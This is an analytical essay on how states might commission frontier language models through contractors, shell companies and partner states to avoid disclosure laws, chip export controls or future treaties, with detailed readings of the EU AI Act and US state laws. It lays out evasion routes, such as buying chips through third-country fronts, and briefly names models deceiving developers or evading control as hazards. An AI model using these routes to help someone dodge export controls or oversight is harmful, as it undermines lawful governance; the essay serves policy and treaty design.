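# How states could build large language models through contractors and proxies, outside regulatory oversight

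## The rules at stake and why a state might use a third party

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to write text, including answers, translations, plans and computer code. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Private companies build nearly all of them, mostly in the United States and China, and governments have begun to write rules for that work. Some rules require developers to disclose what they are doing, and others restrict who may buy the chips used to build the models. The same governments want frontier models for their own intelligence work, cyber operations and ordinary administration.

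A state can build a large language model in its own laboratories, buy one openly, or have someone else build it. The third option matters for regulation because AI rules mostly apply to a particular actor, such as the company that trains the model or the buyer that imports the chips, and a state that works through others can choose that actor. A proxy is a third party that does for a state what the state does not want to do in its own name. Such arrangements can be lawful, as when a ministry uses an exemption written into a statute. A trader who smuggles chips may be working only for himself, and an official's accusation that a foreign government directed him does not prove that it did.

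### What it takes to train a frontier model

Training starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a collection of text cut into short pieces, called tokens. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Specialised chips repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later phases use worked examples, graded answers and practice problems to teach the network to follow instructions.

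Engineers estimate the work with a rule of thumb, about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

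Suppose a ministry, M, pays a firm, F, to train that model. One Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If F gets 40 per cent of that in practice, the run takes about 140 million chip-hours, which is nineteen months on 10,000 chips or about two months on 100,000. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, the run costs about 280 million dollars, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

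*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts of power, so the two-month version of F's run needs a site of roughly 100 megawatts. That is a large industrial load, but the biggest AI data centres can now draw a gigawatt or more, according to the trade magazine R&D World (2026). At the same ratio, a gigawatt site would hold about a million such chips and could in principle finish M's model in under a week. Construction is quick by the standards of heavy industry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site at twelve months and the fastest completed build of a frontier facility at around four months. Experienced staff may be the scarcer input, since few companies have trained models on this scale.

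Chips are easier to count than methods and text, which copy easily and which a regulator has little hope of counting. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines. For this reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through their supply chain to searching for secret data centres. They also treat the size of a training run as a rough stand-in for the danger of the resulting model. A developer can work out the size before the run begins, which nobody can yet do for the model's capabilities. Developers are a third natural target, because a company has an address and officers, and a regulator can question or fine it.

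All three have weaknesses. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart warn that training spread over many sites could let clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips work together, which would undermine any rule that exempts small data centres. Using a third party adds a different kind of weakness, because it can change who counts as the developer, who appears as the buyer and which country the chips are in, while the model and its eventual user stay the same.

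### The rules in force at the end of 2026

Laws on reporting and transparency apply to developers. California's applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, so M's model would exceed both. These laws require disclosures, safety policies and reports of serious incidents, but they do not require F to obtain a licence before it trains the model.

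Export rules require licences for chips. The United States restricts China's access to advanced processors but has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Restrictions on buying, hosting or remotely using large numbers of AI chips are called compute controls. They are the strictest rules that frontier projects currently face, and they apply to people who had no say in writing them.

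The US federal government has chosen voluntary review for the models themselves. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), tells agencies to build a classified test of cyber capabilities, which the Director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

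The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the obvious gap, which is that major developers can decline to take part. M's project would fall through a different gap. The order times access by counting back from a planned release, and a model that F gives only to one ministry may never have the kind of release the order describes.

The disclaimer is also narrow. It denies only that this section of the order creates a power to license, and leaves powers under other statutes unchanged. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain an export licence before sharing two new models with any foreign national, including its own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane recounts in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) that Anthropic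 had about 90 minutes to comply, could not check its users' nationality in that time, and shut the models down for everyone. The department withdrew the demand almost twenty days later in return for commitments on security and early government access. The order's 1 August deadline for the testing process then passed without a publicly confirmed framework.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such steps together amount to de facto licensing. That is a fair description of the rules on releasing models but a poor one of those on training, since the June letter concerned who could receive finished models, and F could have kept training for M throughout.

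Congress may change this. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, but control of both chambers passes to the Democrats in January. The current proposals would apply earlier in development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and that two members of Congress have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that US companies notify the government of frontier training runs, large data centres and large foreign jobs on their cloud computers. If rules like these became law, anyone secretly training a model inside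 the United States would have much more regulation to avoid than they do now.

No treaty in force limits the training of AI models. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the instrument people most easily mistake for one, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI (Council of Europe, 2026) and sets no ceiling on compute. It is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states (Portfolio.hu, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026). On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.

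*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes agreements on compute as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" as of April. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included the point. VOA also reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Three situations for one ministry

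M's reasons for using F depend on whose rule stands in the way.

The rule may be domestic. M and F are in the same country, where the law requires any developer above 10^26 operations to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents. M wants to keep the model and any accidents secret. The official who would enforce the law works for the same state as M.

The obstacle may also be a foreign government. M's own country has no law against the project, but another government refuses to license the chips. F, registered in a third country, orders 100,000 of them as if for an ordinary cloud business, and M pays to use them. The government that refused the license has investigators and leverage over the manufacturer, but no right to enter a building on M's territory.

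The obstacle may also be an agreement with other states. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, restrict research that would weaken the threshold, and verify one another's compliance. Such an agreement is still hypothetical, but suppose that M's state has signed one and that 2 × 10^26 operations is over the limit. F could train the model in secret at home, or in a country that has not signed. Scher and Thiergart work from the assumption that a well-resourced state is trying to defeat the checks on it.

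### Kinds of third party, and how tightly a state holds them

The third party can take several forms. A contractor works for the state under an acknowledged agreement, though the agreement may be classified. A shell company has little business of its own and exists to own chips, sign leases or receive money on behalf of someone else. A front organisation might be a university institute or a software company that does real work but conceals its purpose or the state behind it. The state can also turn to a partner state, whose government hosts the data centre or runs the project itself. One project could use all four, with a shell company to buy the hardware, a partner state to house it, a contractor to supply the engineers and a front organisation to present the work as civilian research.

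The form of F is a poor guide to how much M controls it. Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), a study of the hackers and companies that states use in cyberspace, distinguishes three relationships. Under delegation, the state instructs its proxy and oversees it closely; Maurer's example is the United States and its contractors. Under orchestration, the state gives money, tools or protection to a group that shares its aims but lets the group choose its own actions, as Maurer finds in Iran and Syria. Under sanctioning, the state knows what private actors on its territory are doing and could stop them, but lets them carry on. Maurer draws his cases of sanctioning from the former Soviet Union.

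For M and F, delegation would mean a contract that specifies the model, the deadline and the security rules. M orchestrates if it offers F cheap electricity and a guaranteed customer but lets F decide what to train and how to get the chips. If F smuggles chips for its own commercial reasons and customs officers deliberately ignore it, M's state has tolerated the evasion without ordering it. An investigator who later found the chips in F's data centre could not tell from the chips alone whether the state had directed the purchase, encouraged it or ignored it.

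Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl explain in *The Governor's Dilemma* (2020) why a state, like anyone who governs through an intermediary, wants both competence and control but has to trade one against the other. Competence includes expertise, credibility and the capacity to operate, but an intermediary with these qualities can resist instructions because it has bargaining power and others would hire it. Strict control removes the freedom, and sometimes the independent standing, that made the intermediary useful.

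This trade-off is unusually harsh in frontier AI. A company already able to train M's model has investors, a reputation and its own views on how governments should use its products. M could instead staff a new institute with loyal officials, who would follow orders but might well fail to train the model. A middle option is to make an existing mid-sized firm gradually dependent on M's money, but this is slow and leaves a trail of payments.

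A state may also want to be able to deny that the project was its own, and the denial is more believable when there are fewer instructions, payments and visits to find. But M would use those same means to control F, so making the project easier to deny would weaken M's control. Whether this distance also frees a state from legal responsibility depends on the rules of attribution, which determine when a company's conduct counts as the conduct of a state.

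How much a state gains from deniability depends on the penalty for getting caught. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that the parties to an AI agreement could not halt one another's development by technical means, and that the damage to a violator's reputation would be the main reason to comply. On that assumption, a proxy that hid M's involvement would remove most of the penalty.

### Why not simply grant an exemption?

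A serious objection to this concern is that states make the law. A government that wants a frontier model for its army or intelligence service can write a national security exclusion into the statute, classify the contract, or never regulate the activity. It does not need shell companies, which are expensive and embarrassing when exposed.

The objection is largely right about domestic rules, and American practice supports it. Three days after Executive Order 14409, the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Congressional Research Service describes the memorandum as directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government announced this publicly. In the United States, M would hire F under a classified contract and have little to evade.

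But a ministry is only one part of a state. M may face a parliament that would refuse the money, a court that would stop the project, or a law that its own government cannot amend alone, such as EU law if M is in a member state. It may fear voters more than regulators. M then uses the proxy to hide the project from other parts of the same state, which is an old reason for using one and has little to do with AI law.

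The objection does not hold for foreign export controls, because M cannot exempt itself from another country's licence requirements. M can go without the restricted chips, design its own, rent computing capacity abroad where that is lawful, or obtain the chips through a third party that the exporter does not connect with M.

International agreements fall in between. A state can decline to sign, or can sign and later withdraw, and both are lawful if the text allows them. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that the remaining parties have time to stay ahead of a newcomer. A state that withdraws openly therefore warns the others and encourages them to leave too. A state that cheats through a proxy can go ahead while still benefiting from the others' restraint, which it cannot do by withdrawing openly. This advantage is the best argument for taking proxies seriously in treaty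 design. It gives no state a motive today, because there is no agreement to cheat on, so for now the case for using a proxy is strongest where foreign chip controls constrain a state.

### What the arrangement costs the state

Even there, M takes on risks that an in-house project would reduce, starting with leaks. F's engineers, landlord, bank and chip supplier each know something about the project, which is why Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective means of verification. The model can also leak, because its trained parameters are files that a thief can copy. A firm chosen for its obscurity is unlikely to have better security than other companies, and according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company in mid-2025 met the security level at which it could "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider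 threats".

The second drawback is dependence on the supplier. The United States government faced this problem in February 2026 in a public dispute with Anthropic, which claimed the right to withhold its models from uses that the government considered lawful. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that on 27 February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's systems, and the Secretary of War designated it a supply chain risk. Procurement rules in preparation would require vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights to lawful use. The government could denounce Anthropic publicly and bind it through procurement law because it was an acknowledged supplier. If F refused to continue a secret project, M could not sue without revealing it. If M relied on a foreign company's model, it would also be exposed to that company's government, as every customer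 of Anthropic's two new models discovered in June.

F may also have its own aims. It could keep a copy of the model, sell access to it, inflate its invoices, or use M's protection to import chips for other clients. The standard example of this risk is A. Q. Khan's procurement network, which served Pakistan's nuclear programme and then sold the technology to other states, and a copied model would be far easier to pass on than a centrifuge.

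These drawbacks may help explain why, as of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a state building a frontier model through a proxy to avoid a rule. Governments have open contracts with AI companies, and prosecutors have brought chip-smuggling cases, but those cases show that chips moved without establishing whether any government ordered a model.

There is no treaty to break, and the domestic laws are so new, and require so little before training, that few ministries can have had reason to evade them. Only the foreign chip controls have been strict enough, for long enough, to give a state a strong reason to try. The public count of chips has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which estimates a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes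 another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number with no known owner between hundreds of thousands and millions, compared with the 100,000 needed for M's two-month run.

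## Defence and security work that AI laws exclude

The easiest way for M to keep its model away from AI regulators is to use an exclusion already in the law. Whether the exclusion also protects the contractor depends on its wording, which differs a good deal between Europe and the American states. In Europe the exclusion depends on what an AI system is for, while in the states it depends on whose activity creates the risk. California also gives weight to the terms of a federal contract.

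### The European exclusion

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. It excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that stay outside the Union if their output is used inside it exclusively for those purposes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the text as it stood in June 2026.

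The purpose clause applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", and the EU AI Act's *Recital 24* confirms that this includes private companies. A recital explains a law's articles and helps courts interpret them, but doesn't create rules itself. F therefore gets the same exclusion as M's own laboratory would, so M gains nothing under this clause by using a contractor, a shell company or a front organisation.

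The output clause matters if F is abroad. The Act generally covers foreign suppliers whose systems produce output for use in the Union. According to Recital 22, this is meant to stop European operators from escaping the law by contracting work out to another country. The output clause removes that safeguard for security work, so M could hire F in a third country, leave the system there and import only its answers. Article 2(4) separately excludes foreign authorities that cooperate with European police and courts, but only if they adequately protect people's rights, a condition that Article 2(3) lacks.

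The purpose clause also does not specify whose defence it means. As worded, a foreign ministry that hired a European F could rely on it too. But the reasons in Recital 24 are the member states' responsibility for their own security and the Union's common defence policy. These fit the foreign ministry's case badly, so a court might well read the clause more narrowly.

The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. Under Recital 24, a system supplied for both national security and ordinary policing falls within the Act, and its provider must comply. If M commissions a system for intelligence work alone and later lends it to a city's burglary detectives, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and whoever puts the system to the new use is responsible for compliance.

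This test suits a missile guidance system better than a language model, because the same language model can translate intercepted messages and draft civilian planning letters. An inspector could not tell from the model's parameters which task it was built for, and would have to look at contracts, access lists and usage logs, all of which M can classify.

### Does the exclusion cover the model itself?

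The AI Act separates AI systems, which are the applications people use, from general-purpose AI models, which are the trained networks inside them. Its scope article mentions both, as do the exclusions for scientific research and for development before release, which refer to "AI systems or AI models". The purpose and output clauses of the defence and security exclusion mention only systems.

Read literally, the exclusion covers the assistant that F builds for M's analysts but not the underlying model, which remains subject to the Act, including the duties that apply above 10^25 operations. The legislators named models elsewhere in the same article, so the omission of models here is hard to dismiss as loose drafting.

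M's lawyers would reply that it makes little sense to exempt a military system and then require F to report to Brussels on the network that runs it. They would also cite the competence clause, which protects the state's powers in general and is not limited to systems. The literal reading fits the wording better, but in a real dispute the competence clause would probably protect a member state, though it would not help a ministry from outside the EU.

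F may not need the defence exclusion to train M. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development on models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service, whoever is paying, and this can cover M's whole training run. However, Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and a developer can learn that in the middle of a run. F could argue that it is not the provider of a model it will never put on the market, but it is debatable whether handing a custom-built model to a single ministry counts as putting it on the market.

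A front organisation might claim the exclusion in Article 2(6), which covers models that exist only for scientific research and development. The claim would be plausible from a university institute, but it is false if M's analysts use the model for their daily work, because research is then no longer its sole purpose.

Suppose that two years after delivery, F sells hospitals access to the same model. The security exclusion does not cover those sales, so F has the same duties as any other provider of a general-purpose model. It would then have to document training it did in secret, perhaps on data that M forbids it to describe. F would be wise to keep full records from the start, although the exclusion does not require it to.

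Moving a system from civilian to defence use is much easier than the reverse. Under Recital 24, the Act does not cover M's use for defence of a system sold for civilian purposes, with or without changes. A ministry that is content with a commercial model therefore has little reason to commission a secret one.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, but it has no general exclusion for defence work (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition otherwise covers a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without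 supervision, or evading control.

If M is a US federal agency, F need not assess the risks of M lawfully using the model in a cyber operation. But the risks that thieves steal the parameters from F's data centre, or that F loses control of the model during training, come from F's own work. SB 53 lacks the European wording about the type of entity, so to exclude those risks F would have to persuade a court that a contractor's training run is an activity of the federal government. A loss of control that kills or injures someone is reportable in any case, because it counts as a "critical safety incident" without any reference to catastrophic risk.

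The timing of the law's reporting requirement is also a problem for a customer that wants secrecy. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party for use, even without a public launch. Handing the model to M would normally count as deployment, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. If it did count, F would have to publish the release date, the intended uses and, if it is a large developer, a summary of its risk assessments.

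F can withhold much of this. It may redact what is necessary to protect US national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. Section 5(d) is more powerful. It disapplies the Act "to the extent that it strictly conflicts with" a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. A contract that forbids F to reveal the model's existence would conflict with the duty to publish a report on it, but one that only describes the project as sensitive probably would not. SB 53 does not define a strict conflict, so the agency's contract drafters have a good deal of influence over how much state law applies.

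Section 5(d) applies only to a direct contract between a federal entity and the frontier developer. If M pays a large defence company, which then hires F, no such contract exists and, as the section is worded, F loses this protection. Adding an intermediary for secrecy would therefore weaken F's legal position. If a foreign government's ministry hired F in California, neither the contract clause nor the exclusion for federal activity would apply.

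F's duties also depend on its revenue. Only large developers, those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue including companies under common control, must publish a safety framework and provide regular risk summaries. An institute whose only income was M's contract, about 280 million dollars, would fall below that threshold. It would still have to publish a basic report when it delivered the model and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. Even for them, the maximum is a million dollars per violation, less than half a per cent of the cost of the training run.

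New York and Illinois copied much of this. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity and allows the same redactions. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315 and effective on the same day, but its operative sections contain no equivalent of California's contract clause, so F would have to argue there that federal law overrides the state's. Both statutes define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a ministry that trained the model itself would not be a frontier developer.

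Two duties in the Illinois law would be a problem for a company chosen because it is little known. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop a frontier model in the state, and a private company's statement must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or about $60,000 over a two-month training run. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. New York's bill also has a section on disclosure by large developers.

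The Council of Europe's convention on AI adds little oversight of defence and security work. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, writes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that governments also obtained a wide national security exception to the convention, with a reminder of their duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She finds the exception hard to justify because the older European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope.

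The table applies each instrument to M and F. It assumes that M belongs to an EU member state in the European rows and to the US federal government in the others, and that F is a large developer.

| Law | While F trains | When F delivers to M | If F later sells the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None for development before release, except possibly notice to the Commission | None for a system used only for defence or security; disputed for the model | Full duties for a model with systemic risk |
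| California SB 53 | Safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection; all subject to strict conflict with a federal contract | Transparency report with redactions, subject to the same conflict rule | New report if F has substantially modified the model; less ground for redaction |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety framework; developer disclosure; incident reports within 72 hours | Transparency report with redactions | As in California |
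| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Ownership disclosure; incident reports within 72 hours; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Transparency report with redactions | As in California |
| Council of Europe convention | None: not in force | None: not in force | None: not in force |

The American entries for a later sale are less certain than they look. The duty to report applies to new or substantially modified models, and F could claim that it is selling the public the same model it delivered to M, for which it has already filed a redacted report. The best counterargument is that redactions must be necessary, and F would find it difficult to show that they still are once anyone can buy the model.

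### The case for excluding defence, and the EU case law against it

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives reasons for excluding defence and security work. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so an EU regulator has a weak claim to supervise it. The recital describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI. Defence and security work also has operational needs that an ordinary product regulator may not understand.

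Secrecy is a more practical reason. A public description of M's training data could reveal which communications M can intercept, and a regulator that stored such descriptions would attract spies. This is a strong argument against making F publish information, but a weaker one against making it report in confidence. California already requires large developers to send their assessments of internal risks to a state office confidentially.

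Relying on international law also leaves a gap. The law of armed conflict restricts how M's forces may use a weapon in war, but it does little to ensure that F, in peacetime, protects the model's parameters from theft or notices when the model is deceiving its developers. The frontier laws address these hazards, which are just as serious when the customer is a ministry.

Critics of the European exclusion worry more that governments may invoke national security to use AI that infringes human rights in other fields, such as border control. The member states share no common definition of national security that would stop them. Vogiatzoglou writes that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology all criticised the exclusion heavily.

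The Court of Justice of the European Union has tried to define national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of communications data, it tied national security to serious threats to the state's essential functions and the basic structures of society. It distinguished these from the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime, which belongs to public security. Vogiatzoglou doubts that the distinction works in practice, because it depends partly on how severe and immediate a threat is. Both are hard to judge when F begins training, long before anyone knows which threats the model will help with.

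Vogiatzoglou reads the same judgment as limiting the national security exception to activities that governments carry out entirely by themselves. On her reading, EU law applies once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. She says the exclusion's words "regardless of the type of entity" arguably contradict this, but that the Court's reading of the treaties would prevail over an ordinary regulation. If she is right, the exclusion is weakest where M uses a contractor.

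The precedent may not extend to F, because it concerned companies that the state compelled to act, whereas F chose to sign a paid contract. A court could treat a willing contractor as part of the ministry. It could also hold that EU law applies because F is a private company already regulated under that law, whether or not F consented to the work. Until the Court rules on a suitable case, F cannot be sure that the exclusion covers its work.

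Regulators could also use data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation has its own national security exclusion, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law restricts it to purely governmental processing. Trillions of tokens of text are almost certain to contain personal data about Europeans, much of it from private websites. F's training run could then fall under a data protection authority even if the AI Act did not apply. The authority would check how F handles personal data, but it would have no mandate to assess whether the model can plan a cyberattack.

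Vogiatzoglou also expects economics to limit the use of the exclusion. A supplier with both civilian and security customers would have to build one version that complies with the Act and another just to avoid it, and the second might not be profitable. This argument is persuasive for a company selling border-control software to many agencies, but less so for a frontier model, because a single ministry might cover the whole cost.

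### Contracts in place of rules

When an exclusion takes a project outside the AI regulator's oversight, the contract between the ministry and the company becomes one of the main places to set limits. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the American version of this "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, which binds everyone and is debated publicly by legislators, a contract binds only its signatories, who can change it in private. Tillipman adds that enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls a vendor can keep in place once the government has the model.

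The type of contract affects what a company can do if the government breaches it. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor that objects to the government's conduct must usually keep working and claim money afterwards. Many AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract outside those rules, which give the company only the remedies it negotiated. Neither type helps a company much in stopping a prohibited act before it happens. The company can withdraw its product, but the act may already have taken place by then.

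The Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic tested these limits. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. The company refused to let its model Claude carry out mass domestic surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the department 180 days to make AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He also told it to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this instruction as aimed at technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the government designated it a supply chain risk.

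OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of that designation. The company accepted "any lawful use", with limits based mostly on existing law and the department's own policies. After public criticism, it added that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" could leave room for surveillance that is a by-product of another task, and that the government will usually be the first to interpret the relevant law. She thinks OpenAI's technical controls may be the most meaningful protection. The company runs the model only in its own cloud, can monitor it, and involves staff with security clearances. The published terms do not specify what happens if those controls block something the contract permits.

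Two courts have since ruled differently on Anthropic, under different statutes. On 27 August 2026 a federal district court in California set aside one designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute in that case required a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That statute refers to the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks.

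According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on what a supplier does, not on its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbidding contractors to use it in defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. At the end of September the company was considering a further appeal.

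The appeals court's reasoning affects other suppliers too. If F trains M's model to refuse certain orders, those refusals can become the legal ground for excluding F from defence contracts. A supplier may still ask for limits, and the Pentagon may still agree to them, but a supplier that insists on building them into the model now knowingly risks exclusion.

The dispute also became public only because Anthropic was an independent company with other customers and the money to sue. An institute that M had created, and that depended on M for all its income, would have been very unlikely to refuse. Oversight by the supplier is therefore least likely in this kind of arrangement, which is also the kind that should worry regulators most.

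Tillipman accepts that some public law applies whatever the contract says, including the constitutional limits on searches and the statute on foreign intelligence surveillance. These laws govern how M uses the model but have little bearing on how F trains it or how dangerous it turns out to be. She wants Congress and the courts, rather than procurement officials, to settle such questions.

### Secret tests and the people who can see them

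Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can examine classified programmes, so they are the natural overseers of a secret training run. But they start from what the agency tells them, and they usually ask about money and legality. To judge whether F's model was safe, they would need test results from someone other than M or F.

The classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409 could supply some of these. But developers take part voluntarily, so M and F could leave their model out without breaking the order.

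Because the test is secret, outside researchers cannot tell whether it measures the right things, and a developer has little basis for challenging a finding that the order covers its model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department and has an obvious interest in models that are good at breaking into computers. If M were the NSA, the official deciding whether the order covered the model would also be the model's customer.

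The government has good reasons to keep the questions secret. If they were published, developers could train their models on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks the United States fears most. But the government could publish the method and the general level of the threshold without the questions, and could let outsiders with security clearances check the scoring. Illinois law contains a similar compromise for auditors. A developer must give them unredacted documents, but to protect national security it may require them to read the documents on its premises, without taking notes or removing anything.

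## Who the law treats as the developer

Where no exclusion applies, someone must carry out the duty to publish or report. M pays for the model, F trains it, and a third party, such as a holding company, may own the finished parameters. California and New York place their duties on whoever trains the model. The European Union's law also covers a body that has a model made for it, so hiring F does less to keep M outside the law there.

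### Who trains, who pays and who owns

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. F meets this definition as soon as it starts the training run.

M's position depends on the word "initiated". In ordinary speech, a ministry that orders a model has initiated its training. But the definition ties the word to computing power that the person "intends to use", which suggests a developer partway through a run rather than a customer. M could also argue that F operated the chips, but that argument is weaker if M bought the chips or paid the cloud provider directly, because M then supplied the computing power as well as the order. The definition does not limit a model to one developer, so M and F could both qualify.

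Owning a model does not make anyone a frontier developer. If a developer transfers all its rights to a holding company and then closes, the new owner has trained nothing and the developer can no longer report an incident. The first version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), since replaced, moved the developer's duties to anyone who received full intellectual property rights from a developer that kept none. The amended *RAISE Act* has no such clause. When ownership of a model changes, it only requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement.

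The EU AI Act's term for the developer is "provider". Under Article 3(3), a person, company, public authority or other body is the provider of a general-purpose model if it develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The provider of an AI system can instead put the system into service under its own name.

Suppose M is a tax ministry, which cannot claim the defence exclusion, and F builds a model for its staff. M never sells the model, but Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that supplying a system for one's "own use" counts as putting it into service, and that under Recital 97, a model that its provider builds into such a system counts as placed on the market. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but not of models with systemic risk. M would then be the provider of its own model even though F's engineers did all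 the work. M could still contest this conclusion because it rests on a recital.

### Public bodies, universities and New York's borders

SB 53 does not define "person", so it is unclear whether a government agency can be a frontier developer. The wording suggests that it cannot. The contract clause treats a "federal government entity" and a frontier developer as different parties, and the Act measures a developer's size by gross revenue, which suits a company better than a tax-funded ministry. But section 5(b) requires courts to construe the Act liberally, and a dangerous model poses the same risk whether an agency or a company trained it. Based on the text alone, M is probably not a person under the Act. A federal agency would have a further defence, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government without Congress's consent.

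The question also matters to the University of California, a public body. The Act names it as the preferred host for a public computing cluster but does not exempt universities.

New York exempts government bodies, and it also exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. A university laboratory that trained M's model for daily intelligence work would have trouble qualifying. Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that gives researchers shared computing power, is exempt whatever the work is for, but a separate company would not become exempt by using its machines.

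The New York law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Kwon and Casper call this a significant geographic limitation, and F could avoid the law by training and delivering the model elsewhere. But "operating in whole or in part" is broad. A single M office in Manhattan that used the model every day might bring F back within the law, if a model operates where its users are rather than where its chips are.

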